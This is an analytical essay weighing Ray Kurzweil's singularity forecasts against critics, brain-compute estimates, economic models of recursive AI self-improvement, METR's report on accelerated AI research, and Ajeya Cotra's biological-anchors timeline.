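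But it would run out of chips first. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year while OpenAI's quadruples, OpenAI will need every AI chip in the world before the end of 2030. At that point, the entire stock would have about 15 percent of humanity's computing power. After that, OpenAI could grow no faster than the world total, so it would not match humanity until late 2032, even if nobody else had any chips.

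## Is there a law that makes technology keep accelerating?

If computing keeps getting cheaper at its recent pace, $1,000 worth of it will match all human brains combined about fifty years later than Kurzweil predicted. But he expects the pace to rise, based on a theory he calls the law of accelerating returns.

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. He argues that both use the products of one stage to build the next, so each stage arrives sooner than the last. For example, engineers design new chips on computers that contain the previous generation of chips. As computing gets cheaper, people also spend more on improving it, which speeds up growth further. Each method eventually reaches its limits, and then another replaces it.

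### The equations

Kurzweil puts the theory into equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*. He uses W for the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V for the computing power that a fixed sum buys. More knowledge means better computers, and better computers help people gain knowledge faster:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Here dW/dt is the rate at which knowledge grows, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Substituting the first line into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, whose solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t). This is ordinary exponential growth. When knowledge doubles, its growth rate also doubles, so every doubling takes the same time.

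To get acceleration, Kurzweil adds N, the resources that people devote to computation, and assumes that N also grows exponentially:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)]

This is the double exponential. Knowledge now grows at the rate c₁c₂N, where N is spending, so ten times the spending cuts the doubling time to a tenth. All the acceleration comes from growth in N. If spending levels off, growth becomes plain exponential again.

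Knowledge could also feed back on itself more strongly. If dW/dt = W², each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes ten years, the next takes five, the one after that two and a half, and knowledge becomes infinite after twenty years. Knowledge also becomes infinite at a finite date under any equation of the form dW/dt = Wᵃ if a is greater than one.

Kurzweil rejects the infinite case, partly because he thinks the data fit a double exponential. His first equation avoids infinity, but he calls it conservative because innovations usually multiply one another's effects instead of adding to them. When he includes that multiplication in an equation, dW/dt = Cᵂ with C above one, knowledge again becomes infinite at a finite date.

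He also derives the double exponential from the value of networks. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, proposed that a network of n users is worth n². Kurzweil thinks this is too high and uses n log n, which gives dW/dt = W + W ln W and a double exponential. With Metcalfe's rule, the extra term would be W², and W would become infinite in a finite time. Kurzweil defends his choice only briefly in the appendix, arguing that when the internet doubles in size, its value to each user rises but does not double.

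### The equations against his own figures

The formula that Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century machines has the same shape as his double exponential. In the formula, the growth rate of computing per dollar rises by 1.2 percent a year, so if the theory is right, the resources for computation (N) should have grown by 1.2 percent a year.

But the main text of the 2005 book forecasts that spending will rise tenfold between 2005 and 2030, or about 10 percent a year. According to the equations, the doubling time would then shrink tenfold, from about 14 months to about six weeks. The fitted curve gives a doubling time of ten months in 2030, so the equations, the curve and the spending forecast can't all be right.

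The longer record also counts against the theory. People spend far more on computing than they did in the 1950s, yet performance per dollar is improving by about 50 percent a year, close to its average from 1940 to 2002. A small change to the equation would explain this:

dW/dt = kNW^φ

Here k is a constant. If φ is below one, each advance makes the next one harder. Exponentially growing spending then produces only plain exponential growth, whose rate settles at c₄/(1 − φ). If spending grows 10 percent a year and performance per dollar grows 50 percent, φ is about 0.76. Kurzweil's equation has φ = 1, and he never tests that value separately.

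### Relays, tubes, transistors, chips

Kurzweil's main evidence is his chart of 49 machines, which covers five types of hardware. In chronological order, they are the electromechanical calculators used in the 1890 American census, the relay machines that broke German codes, the vacuum-tube computer that predicted Eisenhower's election for CBS, the transistor machines used in the first space launches, and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only integrated circuits, but the improvement shown on the chart began decades before them.

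Some critics say that no exponential trend lasts, and point to rabbits in Australia, which multiplied until they ran short of food and space. Kurzweil agrees that any single technology follows an S-curve, speeding up and then levelling off, but he expects a new technology to replace it each time. He considers the resources behind this growth almost unlimited, because each stage supplies better tools and because human ingenuity and changing markets keep offering new options.

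Tyler Emerson, commenting on an early review of the 2005 book, argued that a century of growth through five kinds of hardware puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects that growth to slow. Engineers have found a successor to the existing hardware four times. That is a reason for optimism, but it doesn't establish a law or show that the next successor will arrive on time or improve faster than the last.

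The sixth type of hardware that Kurzweil expected is late. In 2001 he wrote that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits would take over, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes. Manufacturers now stack memory chips, but AI processors are still silicon integrated circuits. The switch from CPUs to GPUs preserved much of the price trend after 2015, as his theory would suggest, but it was a change of design within the fifth type of hardware.

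An exponential is also hard to tell from the first half of an S-curve. The simplest S-curve, the logistic, has the formula W = M/(1 + e^(−rt)), where M is the ceiling and r is the early growth rate. When W has reached a tenth of its ceiling, the exponential that matched it at the start is only 11 percent too high. Halfway up, where W grows fastest in absolute terms, the exponential is too high by a factor of two, which is too small a gap to notice on a chart that covers twenty powers of ten.

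### The chart of milestones

Kurzweil claims that the same acceleration runs through the whole history of life. In his 2001 essay, he writes that the first cells took billions of years, the major changes of the Cambrian period tens of millions, *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands, and fire and the wheel tens of thousands. He says that by the year 1000 a major change took a century or two, and by 2001 only a few years. In his 2005 book, he plots these kinds of milestones on logarithmic scales, with the time since each event on one axis and the time until the next event on the other. The points fall close to a straight line.

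Almost any list of events would produce such a line. If something happened a million years ago and the next event on the list has also happened, the wait between them was less than a million years, so no point can lie above the diagonal. Suppose a historian picks one event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million, one from ten million, and so on down to ten years ago. Every wait is 90 percent of the time since the earlier event, and the line is straight. The waits shrink towards zero at the present day because the historian measured everything from then, and someone who made a list the same way in 1900 would have found history accelerating towards 1900.

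Kurzweil used fifteen lists from different authors and reference works to counter the suspicion that he had picked events to fit the trend. That removes his personal bias, but all the authors were looking back from roughly the same date, and people remember recent events in more detail. Part of the acceleration is real, since tools changed far more in the last ten thousand years than in the hundred thousand before. But a forecast for 2045 depends on recent decades, and nobody can yet tell which events from those decades belong on the list.

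Kurzweil took 28 of his milestones from the physicist Theodore Modis, who had merged similar events from several lists. In 2002 Modis fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to the milestones and, unlike Kurzweil, preferred the S-curve, which put the fastest change at about the present, with slower change to follow. His result also challenges Kurzweil's reply about successive technologies, because a long chain of S-curves can itself level off. But Modis had to judge which events were equally important, so the weaknesses of the lists also affect his forecast of a slowdown.

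The 2001 essay contains one prediction with a deadline. Kurzweil wrote that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling every decade, so people would see a century of progress, at the 2001 rate, in 25 years. Those 25 years are now over, and by his forecast the rate should be almost six times what it was in 2001. He gave no unit for "progress", so nobody can measure it directly, but if economic growth is a fair stand-in, there has been nothing close to a sixfold rise.

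### Do ideas get harder to find?

The philosopher David Thorstad objects that research has diminishing returns. People tend to find the easy improvements first, so steady progress takes more and more effort. He relies partly on work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than eighteen times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Moore's law held for those decades because companies kept hiring more researchers. In the modified equation, a φ below one represents these diminishing returns.

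Thorstad adds that a process with many parts can get stuck on the slowest one. The economist Robin Hanson had described a similar problem in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. A tractor has thousands of parts, and a spectacular improvement in one usually makes the tractor only slightly better. Hanson still thought another leap in growth might be near, because he saw economic history as a few abrupt jumps to much faster growth. On his view, diminishing returns within one era don't rule out another jump, but a smooth curve through the past is a poor guide to when it will come.

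Kurzweil replies that computers increasingly do the research themselves, so research effort can grow as fast as the problems get harder. This is possible in principle, but until recently computers were tools for human researchers, and companies could add effort only by paying for more people and machines.

### Cheaper computing and the demand for it

The acceleration in Kurzweil's equations depends on growing spending, so it matters what buyers do when the price falls. In *Singularity draft review*, the economist John Quiggin, posting as John Q (2005), saw two possibilities. Computers might do mostly the same things as before, very fast and at almost no cost, in which case their contribution to economic growth would fade to zero. Or digital technology might take over more and more of the economy, as it had with photography and music, and those sectors would start to improve as fast as computers.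 His example was communications, where productivity growth was 4 or 5 percent a year for decades and then jumped to 70 percent around 1990.

Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, meaning how strongly purchases respond to price. If the price halves and the elasticity is 0.5, people buy 1.4 times as much computing and spend 29 percent less on it. If the elasticity is 1.5, they buy 2.8 times as much and spend 41 percent more. Computing's share of the economy shrinks in the first case and grows in the second. Only an elasticity very close to one gives the familiar growth of around 3 percent a year. In 2005 Quiggin thought the elasticity was slightly above one.

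He said it might stay there because steady improvement in some tasks, such as weather forecasting, takes exponentially more computing. Exponential growth in computing power then produces only steady gains in what people can do with it.

Quiggin also thought people who work with computers overestimate the general pace of change. His copy of Kurzweil's book took six weeks to arrive from the United States, as long as it would have taken in his great-grandfather's day. Productivity growth outside the sectors affected by computers had been slowing for decades, and he found nothing in recent biotechnology comparable to penicillin or the contraceptive pill. He reported the advocates' answer that slow cars won't matter once people can upload their brains into computers and transmit them at the speed of light, but he found much of it unconvincing.

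He republished the review with new comments in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), whose subtitle places superhuman AI twenty years away, "like fusion power". In November, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026) applied the argument to AI companies. Demand for AI is growing fast as its price falls, but perhaps not fast enough to repay the builders of data centres. If AI transforms coding and mathematics but leaves most other work unchanged, he expects investors to lose most of their money and construction to stop abruptly. He considers this slightly more plausible than an AI takeover of the whole economy, but thinks no one can be sure.

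The economist Arnold Kling discusses the work of the researcher Ilkka Tuomi, who argued that computers improve in response to demand and that their doubling time is closer to three years than to eighteen months. If Tuomi is right about demand, a fall in spending would also slow the improvement.

The economist William Nordhaus tested a related idea in 2021. In his model, growth accelerates sharply if cheap information can replace ordinary labour and materials easily enough. Early signs would include faster productivity growth and a rising share of income for the owners of capital. Capital's share had risen, but most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that the singularity was not near. His data predate the current AI boom, so they can't rule out a change since.

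Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's abilities are already taking off, but they consider economic growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years. They think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline, and they call that massive.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI that does research would bring Kurzweil's feedback loop closer to reality. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the loop must be for progress to keep accelerating even if companies add no more researchers or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It happens if the product of three numbers is greater than one:

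1. The return to research, or how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows. Algorithms improve when a model needs less training compute to reach the same ability. Both quantities have roughly tripled each year, so this number is about 1.
2. The extra research effort that comes from a more capable model. Researchers have almost no direct evidence for this number.
3. The gain in capability from better algorithms. The paper puts it at about 6.5, measuring capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores.

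The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra ECI point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues use Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to estimate how close AI companies are to this threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was still doubtful. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded, and Cunningham and colleagues think even that is probably too high.

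On these figures, the three numbers multiply to about 0.56. A 1 percent improvement in algorithms eventually leads to another 0.56 percent, then 0.32 percent, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 percent. AI makes progress faster, but the process still needs new people and new computers from outside.

However, the result is very sensitive to the inputs. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 estimate, and the paper also lists a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year. The growth of research effort is just as uncertain, because OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had risen a hundredfold in six months. Changing one input at a time moves the threshold a long way:

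| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 10-fold | 32% |

If we use the second row, the estimated 9 percent would already be enough. The calculation is more useful for identifying what companies need to measure than for determining whether the loop sustains itself.

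An acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose two processes each use half the computing in a training run, and AI cuts the computing needed for one of them by a factor of a hundred. The total falls by only about half, because the other process hasn't changed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it's easy to check whether a change worked, which could produce spurts of progress that stop when a harder step limits the pace. Faster progress on such tasks also need not carry over to the rest of the economy.

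The most direct evidence so far comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and employs some of the same economists. Its researchers examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and reported on 5 November 2026 that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, but called that figure very uncertain.

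Much of this is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help other developers go faster. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. It also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

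The evidence for the speed-up also depends on models that the public can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump and no lasting change of pace. This may explain part of the disagreement that Noahpinion describes in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* The technologist Ramez Naam, writing in September, before METR's report, saw no acceleration yet and expected diminishing returns. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has sped up but find that each step takes more resources than the last.

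METR's figures are compatible with a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself, since such a loop can still double the pace for a while. The latest staff reports suggest a stronger loop. Users of Anthropic's best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If those reports are taken at face value, the doubling would pass the 15 percent threshold if the new model scored less than about 4.5 ECI points higher. But the answers came from informal polls, and METR treated them as very weak evidence. Even if the answers are accurate, an engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for the same experiments to finish.

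Even a lasting acceleration of this kind would not put computing prices back on Kurzweil's curve. Better algorithms can reduce the amount of computing a machine needs to do a person's work, but each calculation costs the same as before unless AI also speeds up chip design and manufacturing.

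## Does a machine with a brain's computing power have a brain's abilities?

Computing power alone does not give a machine abilities. Kurzweil illustrates this in his 2005 book by counting the calculations inside a one-kilogram rock. The rock contains about 10²⁵ atoms, which vibrate, share electrons and generate changing electromagnetic fields. He estimates that their state at any moment amounts to at least 10²⁷ bits and that each bit changes about 10¹⁵ times per second, so the rock performs about 10⁴² calculations per second (cps).

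That is 10¹⁶ times his figure for all human brains, and ten million times what the world's factories would have to produce in a year for the billionfold claim to be true. But the rock does nothing useful, because its atoms are arranged more or less at random.

Kurzweil uses the rock to define computational efficiency, the share of an object's activity that does useful work. You can time a fall by dropping the rock, which he generously counts as one calculation per second, so the rock's efficiency is 10⁻⁴². A brain weighs roughly as much and does 10¹⁶ useful calculations per second, so its efficiency is 10⁻²⁶. Under what he calls the equivalence principle, if a simpler method gives the same result, only the simpler method's calculations count, so he uses 10¹⁶ instead of his higher figure of 10¹⁹.

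The rule is sensible, but he doesn't apply it to computers. His price curve counts every calculation a chip can perform, including those a better program wouldn't need. If he applied the rule to computers too, a computer's rating would depend on its software, and a price list wouldn't be enough to determine it.

He does accept that software matters. He writes that hardware with the capacity of a brain, or even of whole villages or nations, is "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level ability. He expected researchers to get the software by reverse-engineering the brain, which means working out its methods from scans and experiments and then writing programs that use them.

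### Can researchers copy the brain's software?

Kurzweil's plan was to model the brain one region at a time. Researchers at the University of Texas, for example, gave their simulation of the cerebellum a classic learning test. When a tone is repeatedly paired with a puff of air on the eyelid, a person learns to blink at the tone alone after one or two hundred trials. After the researchers tuned its parameters, the simulation learned this association much as people and animals do. When they deleted parts of the network, it failed in ways similar to rabbits with damage to the same region.

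This was a success, but in an unusually regular part of the brain. For vision, Kurzweil cited only preliminary models of two areas, and he counted thirty-six more areas. He calls the cerebral cortex, which handles planning and language, the least understood part of the brain. The working models therefore covered little of what people usually mean by thinking.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves attacked this part of the forecast in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, which MIT Technology Review published in October 2011. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get it: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain without fully understanding it, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these likely to work by 2045.

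They called their main reason the "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system, they typically need more specialized knowledge to describe it and have to keep expanding their theories. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they say that neuroscientists find more variation among neurons the closer they look, so the brain gets harder to understand as knowledge grows. In the growth equations, this means φ is well below one for brain science, and each discovery makes the next one harder. In a passage quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, they argued that meeting Kurzweil's date would require a massive acceleration in understanding "every facet of the human brain".

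Kurzweil complained in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011) that Allen had apparently not read the book his title played on, since Allen cited only the 2001 essay. Kurzweil had written the book partly to answer critics who said that software had stopped advancing or that the brain was too complicated.

Kurzweil answers in the book that a system can be simpler to describe as a whole than in its parts. It takes complicated equations to describe the physics of one transistor, but only a few formulas to describe what a circuit of hundreds of transistors does when it multiplies two numbers. He thinks the same is true of brain regions, so researchers can ignore most of the detail in a neuron once they know what the region computes. He also thinks much of that detail is random.

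However, engineers design a multiplier so that its users can ignore the physics, and evolution had no reason to do the same. Allen and Greaves made this point in a passage quoted in Kling's *The Complexity Brake*, writing that evolution has shaped every structure in the brain for a particular job, whereas a computer has billions of identical transistors. The cerebellum supports Kurzweil's view, because the same circuit recurs throughout it. Nobody had comparable evidence for the whole cortex, so his confidence rested on extrapolating from the parts that researchers understood best.

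Cannon (2011) replied differently in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, arguing that with good enough scanners, people could model and simulate a brain they didn't understand. Allen and Greaves had already compared this to simulating a bird's flight from a complete diagram of its anatomy, an analogy that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats. The diagram isn't enough, because you also have to know how the parts work together. The failure to simulate the worm *C. elegans* from its wiring map supports them. Cannon could answer that a wiring map is a poor scan and that a better one would record the strength and behaviour of each connection. That may be right, but the people making the scan would still have to know which properties to record.

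*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that prominent debates about AI's future are mostly philosophical disagreements about how technology changes over time, and much less about the technology itself. This describes much of the exchange. In 2011 both sides had access to the same neuroscience research, but they disagreed about whether the next discoveries would come faster or slower. Allen and Greaves also made a claim about the technology itself, that the software would require either a deep understanding of cognition or a system that copied or rivaled the brain, which nobody knew how to build. AI developers have since tested that claim.

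### How much information is in the genome?

Kurzweil also argues from the size of the human genome that the brain's design must be manageable. The genome contains about 800 million bytes. Because it is very repetitive, he estimates that it would compress to between 30 and 100 million bytes, of which slightly more than half describes the brain's initial state. He points out that this is smaller than Microsoft Word. If a genome that small can produce a brain, he reasons, the brain's basic design can't be as complicated as its trillions of connections make it seem.

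The biologist P. Z. Myers argued in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* (2010) that the genome does not contain the brain's design. He was responding to press reports that Kurzweil expected scientists to reverse-engineer the brain by 2020. Genes specify proteins, but the brain takes shape during development as cells divide, move and respond to one another, so you can't read its structure from the genetic sequence.

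Kurzweil replied that he had used the genome's size only to estimate how complex the brain's design is, and had never proposed to reverse-engineer the brain from the genome. Myers still disagreed. In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010), he answered that the genome is a seed of information, and that the activities and interactions that follow from it add more and more information.

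Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) noted that the two men agreed that nobody can work out the brain by examining the genome. Years earlier, in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil had estimated that a brain's connections hold a million times as much information as the genome, because genes specify processes that start with a lot of randomness and the brain then organizes itself as the person encounters the world. So he also thought that development and experience add information, and claimed only that the initial instructions are short.

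A short recipe can still be very hard to find. A strong encryption key fits into 32 bytes, but nobody can guess it, because there are 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. The genome's recipe also depends on a working cell, a womb and years of experience, and Kurzweil's byte count includes none of these beyond a small allowance for the cell's machinery. The genome therefore puts a rough limit on how much brain design people inherit, but not on how long scientists will take to understand that design, which a forecast needs.

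Later language models support one part of the argument. Their core design, a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text, fits into a few hundred lines of code. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion adjustable numbers, which take up 350 billion bytes at 16 bits each. Training set these numbers, starting from random values, much as Kurzweil thought experience fills in the connections of a brain.

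### Does the machine have to understand anything?

The philosopher John Searle objected that a computer running a program doesn't understand anything, however good its answers are. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and the person follows the rules to assemble replies that look fluent. Searle argued that neither the person nor the program understands Chinese, because handling symbols by their shapes isn't the same as knowing what they mean.

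Even if Searle is right, the forecast can still be right, because it can be read as a claim about performance. Suppose the person in the room passes out a correct proof of an open conjecture. Mathematicians can check and use the proof without settling whether anything in the room understood it. Critics of Kurzweil's dates can take the same view. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who argues in *The Singularity Is Far* that Kurzweil's future is less likely than Kurzweil supposes, dismisses Searle only in passing.

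The objection matters more for Kurzweil's claim that people will merge with machines. If virtual neurons in the cloud only imitate thought, a person who relies on them for most of their thinking might solve more problems without having a larger mind. His claim requires the extension to be part of "us", and a performance test can't show that it is.

### What does a count of calculations leave out?

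A processor needs memory to hold the data it works on. Kurzweil estimates that a brain's functional memory, meaning what a program would have to store to do the same job, is about 10¹³ bits. Counting everything in the brain's connections raises his estimate to 10¹⁸ bits. Nvidia's H100 chip matches one brain's speed on Carlsmith's central estimate, but it holds only 80 gigabytes, or 6.4 × 10¹¹ bits.

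Data also have to move. In a brain, each synapse holds its own strength and applies it on the spot. An H100 fetches most of its numbers from separate memory at about 3.35 trillion bytes per second. If a simulation fetched one byte for each spike that arrives at a synapse, one brain would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ bytes per second. The number of chips it takes to match a brain therefore depends on what we choose to match:

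| What the chips have to match | One brain | H100 chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, Carlsmith's central estimate | 10¹⁵ operations per second | 1 |
| Speed, Kurzweil's estimate | 10¹⁶ calculations per second | 10 |
| Functional memory, Kurzweil's estimate | 10¹³ bits | 16 |
| Memory traffic, one byte per arriving spike | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ bytes per second | 3 to 300 |
| Memory of every connection, Kurzweil's estimate | 10¹⁸ bits | 1.6 million |

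Well-designed programs can reduce some of these numbers, for example by fetching data once and using them many times. AI companies do this by serving many users together. When a simple language model writes for one user, it uses each stored 16-bit number for about two operations per word or word fragment. An H100 could do about 600 operations in the time it takes to fetch that number, so it runs at around one three-hundredth of its peak speed. It gets near its peak only if it handles about 300 conversations at once. A chip that matches a brain's computing power on paper may therefore be dividing that power among 300 conversations, each of which gets far less computation than a brain uses.

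The count also leaves out precision and energy. A 64-bit operation takes far more circuitry than a 4-bit one, and a data centre uses far more power than a brain for the same number of operations. Kurzweil notes that a few transistors can perform a calculation with continuous signals, as neurons do, while a digital version takes thousands.

Training is different, because leaving it out can favour either side. A speed rating doesn't measure how long a machine needs to learn a skill. A team at one of Kurzweil's companies spent years teaching a computer to recognize continuous speech, using thousands of hours of recordings. Afterwards anyone could copy the result to another computer in seconds, so the training had to be done only once. People can't copy skills this way. If you learn French, I still have to learn it from the beginning, and so does each new generation.

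### Can we add up brains?

Kurzweil's total for the human race is a fair measure of how many calculations human brains perform each second, but it is a poor guide to what humanity can achieve, overstating it in some ways and understating it in others.

In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game of chess over the internet against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move with advice from strong young players. If brainpower could simply be added up, the team had at least 50,000 times as much as he did. Kasparov won, though he found the game extraordinarily hard. The crowd and its advisers played much better than an average member would have, but nowhere near 50,000 times better than one good player.

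Computer designers have a formula for this, called Amdahl's law. If a fraction s of a task has to happen in sequence and n workers share the rest perfectly, the work goes faster by a factor of

1/(s + (1 − s)/n)

If 1 percent of a task has to be done sequentially, even 8.2 billion workers can finish it at most 100 times as fast as one. Translating ten thousand unrelated books has almost no sequential part, so ten thousand translators can do it about ten thousand times as fast as one. Finding one deep proof is closer to being entirely sequential.

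People also exchange information very slowly. Meister and Zheng estimate the rate of human behaviour at ten bits per second. At that rate, a brain makes at least 10¹⁴ calculations for each bit it sends out, on Carlsmith's central figure. An H100 can exchange data with neighbouring chips several hundred billion times as fast as a person sends it out. Much of what brains do is also duplicated. Billions of people recognize faces, keep their balance and understand speech at the same time, and the sum includes this work for every one of them. Under Kurzweil's own equivalence principle, repeated work that contributes nothing to a joint result shouldn't count towards that result.

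The sum can also be too low. People specialize, as a hospital's surgeon, anaesthetist and pharmacist do. They also write things down, so a student can use the ideas of mathematicians and engineers who died centuries ago and aren't counted in the 10²⁶. A lone brain with 10¹⁶ cps and no inherited knowledge would achieve very little, and it isn't obvious that ten billion such brains would do much better at first.

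A machine with the same total speed has some of these problems too. On today's hardware, 10²⁶ cps would take about 100 billion H100s, and Amdahl's law applies to them as it does to people. The chips communicate far faster than people and can share learned information, so they should lose less efficiency when working together, but how much less depends on the task and the software.

The totals may not even be comparable on a single scale. Kevin Kelly argues on his blog, The Technium, that intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, each with its own range. If it had one dimension, we could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, but no one has found such a ranking. If he is right, a machine could exceed all humans at some kinds of thinking while falling short of a single human at others. His view allows for a machine that is better at everything,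 but it means that "more intelligent than all of humanity" has no definite meaning unless we specify which kinds of thinking we are comparing.

### What current AI systems show

The change is clearest in mathematics. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score in the leading contest for school students. The hardest level of FrontierMath, a test by Epoch AI, has research-level problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score on this level was about 5 percent in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version in September 2026.

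The people who write such a test know the answers, so a perfect score can't show that a machine has outdone mathematicians as a group. New results are better evidence. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs that a computer can check line by line, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Mathematicians will need time to judge how important the results are.

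Designers built these systems without reverse-engineering a brain. They took only the loose idea of a neural network from biology, and trained the networks on text and on problems with checkable answers. They also had far less computing power than all human brains combined. At the end of 2025, all the computing power available to OpenAI equalled about one five-thousandth of that of the world's brains on Carlsmith's estimate, or one sixty-thousandth on Kurzweil's figure of 10²⁶. Even if it quadrupled again in 2026, it would be below a thousandth on Carlsmith's estimate, and OpenAI uses most of it for other things.

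The same systems can be unreliable when a job is long or its goal is vague. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the models have improved since. But the agents failed at judging what would count as a good answer, and it isn't clear that faster chips would improve that judgment.

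This weakens the strongest part of Allen and Greaves's argument. They thought building a brain's equivalent from scratch was unlikely by 2045, but at least in mathematics, developers have made a lot of progress that way without understanding how people think. The complexity brake may be real in neuroscience, but it didn't hold back a technology that made little use of neuroscience.

The critics were right, though, that software needs its own progress. Nvidia began selling the H100 in 2022, and the chip's speed hasn't changed since, but it can now run models that solve problems no model could solve then. If the chip matched a brain's computing power in 2022, it still does, so the improvement came from more training compute and better methods.

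Kurzweil was more accurate about what machines would be able to do than about how developers would build them. He expected machines to learn from data by adjusting themselves, as his speech programs had and as language models do. He also observed that aircraft engineers don't reproduce the physiology of birds. But he predicted that technology would move towards copying nature, and he treated the brain's blueprint as the most compelling source of software. If developers don't need that blueprint, then progress in brain scanning, his main basis for predicting when the software will arrive, is a poor guide.

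The mathematics results also weaken the hardware argument, and they suggest that his date could be too late. He assumes that matching one human's intelligence requires as much computing power as a brain has. If systems with less than a thousandth of humanity's capacity can produce new mathematics, a machine might outperform every mathematician long before it reaches 10²⁶ cps. A machine that does reach 10²⁶ cps might still need a person to check whether it has answered the right question.

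The amount of computing needed for a given ability also changes as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, training a model to a given level would take 59,000 times less computing after ten years. That reduction is larger than the gap between Carlsmith's low and high estimates for one brain.

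## Can comparisons with the brain date human-level AI?

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the most detailed forecast of human-level AI based on comparisons with the brain. She released it for comment in September 2020 as *Draft report on AI timelines*, warning that many of its numbers were not final. Her median date was about 2050, which many people who follow AI closely now think is too late. She erred mostly by underestimating how fast algorithms would improve, and much less in anything to do with the brain.

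Kurzweil asked when a cheap machine would run as fast as a brain, whereas Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a machine to do what people do. She therefore had to estimate training compute, the total number of operations it takes to produce a model. She was forecasting "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She pictured a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research.

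### From a brain to a date

Her method has five steps:

1. Estimate the brain's computing power. Carlsmith's central figure is 10¹⁵ operations per second.
2. Use biology to make several guesses at the training compute a comparable machine would need. Cotra called these guesses "biological anchors".
3. Give each anchor a probability.
4. Project how fast better algorithms will reduce the requirement, how fast computing will get cheaper, and how much a developer will spend on one training run.
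5. For each year, work out the probability that a developer can afford enough training.

The lowest anchor is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. The highest is the computation all nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, which eventually produced the human brain. Nematode worms are so numerous that Cotra could ignore every other animal when estimating this total.

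Between these extremes, she imagined training a neural network about as powerful as a brain. Larger networks need more training examples, and she extrapolated from existing models to get about 22 trillion examples for a typical transformative model. The total computation also depends on how long the network must run before it gets feedback on its performance, which she called the effective horizon length. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, but one that learns to run a company might not get any for a year.

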